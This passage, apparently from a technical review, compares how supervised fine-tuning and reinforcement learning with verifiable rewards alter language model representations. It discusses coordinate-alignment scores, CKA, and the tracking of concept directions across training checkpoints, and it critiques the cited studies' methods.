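Checkpoints from one line of training should keep their coordinates in correspondence, so Chan and colleagues also tested whether they do. They computed the Procrustes alignment $Q$ between the two models' hidden states and measured how far each coordinate of one model spreads over the coordinates of the other. With $D$ as the models' width, the score is:

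$$H_{\text{inv}} = 1 + \frac{1}{D\ln D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} Q_{ij}^2 \ln Q_{ij}^2$$

The score is 1 if every coordinate matches exactly one coordinate of the other model, and 0 if every coordinate spreads evenly over all of the other model's coordinates. A random rotation scores about $0.73/\ln D$, where $D$ is the width, which gives 0.10 for $D = 1{,}536$. The table lists all the pairs that Chan and colleagues tested on the mathematics solutions. GRPO, DAPO, PPO and PSR are reinforcement learning algorithms.

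| Starting model | Later model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron 1.5B | GRPO, long run | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model with reasoning | PPO | 0.634 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | DAPO | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-PSR | PSR | 0.812 |
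| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B | GRPO | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo 0.5B | GRPO | 0.992 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the score is barely above that of a random rotation. The long RLVR run's score of 0.161 is only a little higher. It means that each coordinate spreads over the equivalent of about 470 others, although Chan and colleagues describe the rotation as nearly a one-to-one matching of coordinates. The same calculation gives about 700 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.5 for the SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B model.

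The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore doesn't fully explain the scores. The amount of training may matter as much as the kind, since the long RLVR run's score is much closer to the fine-tuned pair's than to those of the SimpleRL-Zoo models. The table has only one fine-tuned pair, and its low score could also come from DeepSeek's data or the length of its training.

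The score for the long RLVR run rose to 0.863 after Chan and colleagues trained the two models separately for embeddings, which they interpret as realignment. But the embedding objective depends on cosines between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so it does not directly push the two models' coordinates back together. Many of the coordinates may never have moved far. The best-fitting rotation is poorly determined along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, which could make a model's coordinates look more mixed than they are.

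RLVR had little effect on how well the embeddings performed. Chan and colleagues trained the models from before and after RLVR in the same way, and in each of four pairs, the average scores on three benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points. The instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, their fine-tuned example, scored 12 points below its base model on multilingual tasks but up to 1 point above it on code and on searches that require reasoning. The CKA comparison used a different pair, so these scores can't show that the drop in CKA caused a drop in performance.

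### Following individual concepts through training

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, followed individual concepts through checkpoints of their own training runs. For each concept, they took the hidden states of sample inputs at one layer and recorded their average direction, their range of lengths, and their span. With $x_i$ as the hidden states and $a$ as their average direction, scaled to length 1, the span is the largest cosine distance from that direction:

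$$s_a = \max_i \left(1 - \frac{x_i \cdot a}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right)$$

After the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained with GRPO on 500 GSM8K problems for 750 steps, its accuracy on other GSM8K problems rose from 0.512 to 0.536. Across 18 mathematical concepts and five layers, most representations barely changed. The clearest exception was the concept of a minute as a unit of time, whose span at layer 27, the last layer, fell from 0.711 to 0.594.

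This design isolates RLVR well because every checkpoint comes from one run that began with a base model. Most concepts were stable, which also agrees with the score of 0.948 for SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B, which started from the same base model and used the same algorithm on mathematics problems. The exception is less convincing because Tang and colleagues picked it from 90 combinations of concept and layer. The span also depends entirely on the most distant sample, so one unusual sentence could cause the whole change. An average distance would be more stable.

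In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used PPO with LoRA to train Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, to answer questions about pictures. They tracked visual concepts at five layers. The average directions hardly moved except at the last layer, where the cosine distance from the starting direction reached about 0.026 (an angle of 13 degrees). The last layer also prepares the model's answer, so this change may not reflect a difference in how the model represents the pictured objects.

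For comparison, they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch. Concept directions in its image encoder rotated at every depth they tested. The average span fell from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the final block but grew in several earlier blocks. The contrast with reinforcement learning is unsurprising, because pretraining has to create the representations. The experiments also differ in architecture, data and amount of training, so they can't measure how much more pretraining changes a language model than post-training does.

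### Why the stages are hard to rank

Chan and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning restructures representations while RLVR preserves them. But Zhao and colleagues found CKA above 0.98 through most of OLMo 2 32B after what they describe as supervised fine-tuning. Both groups used linear CKA, so the formula can't explain the disagreement.

Differences in inputs and training can probably explain why the two studies got different results. Chan and colleagues compared individual tokens in long mathematical solutions, which resemble the text that DeepSeek's fine-tuning taught the model to write. Zhao and colleagues averaged over whole prompts from general benchmarks, which hides many differences between tokens. Fine-tuning a model to follow ordinary instructions may also change it much less than fine-tuning it to reason at length.

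The type of data could still produce a difference between the methods. In RLVR, a model learns from its own attempts, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so small parameter changes may be enough to make the successful ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses usually come from people or other models and can be much less probable under the starting model. Testing this would require training copies of one base model with each method until they reached the same accuracy, then comparing their representations with the base model's on the same texts. A third copy, fine-tuned on correct solutions generated by the base model, would show whether the source of the responses matters more than the training method.
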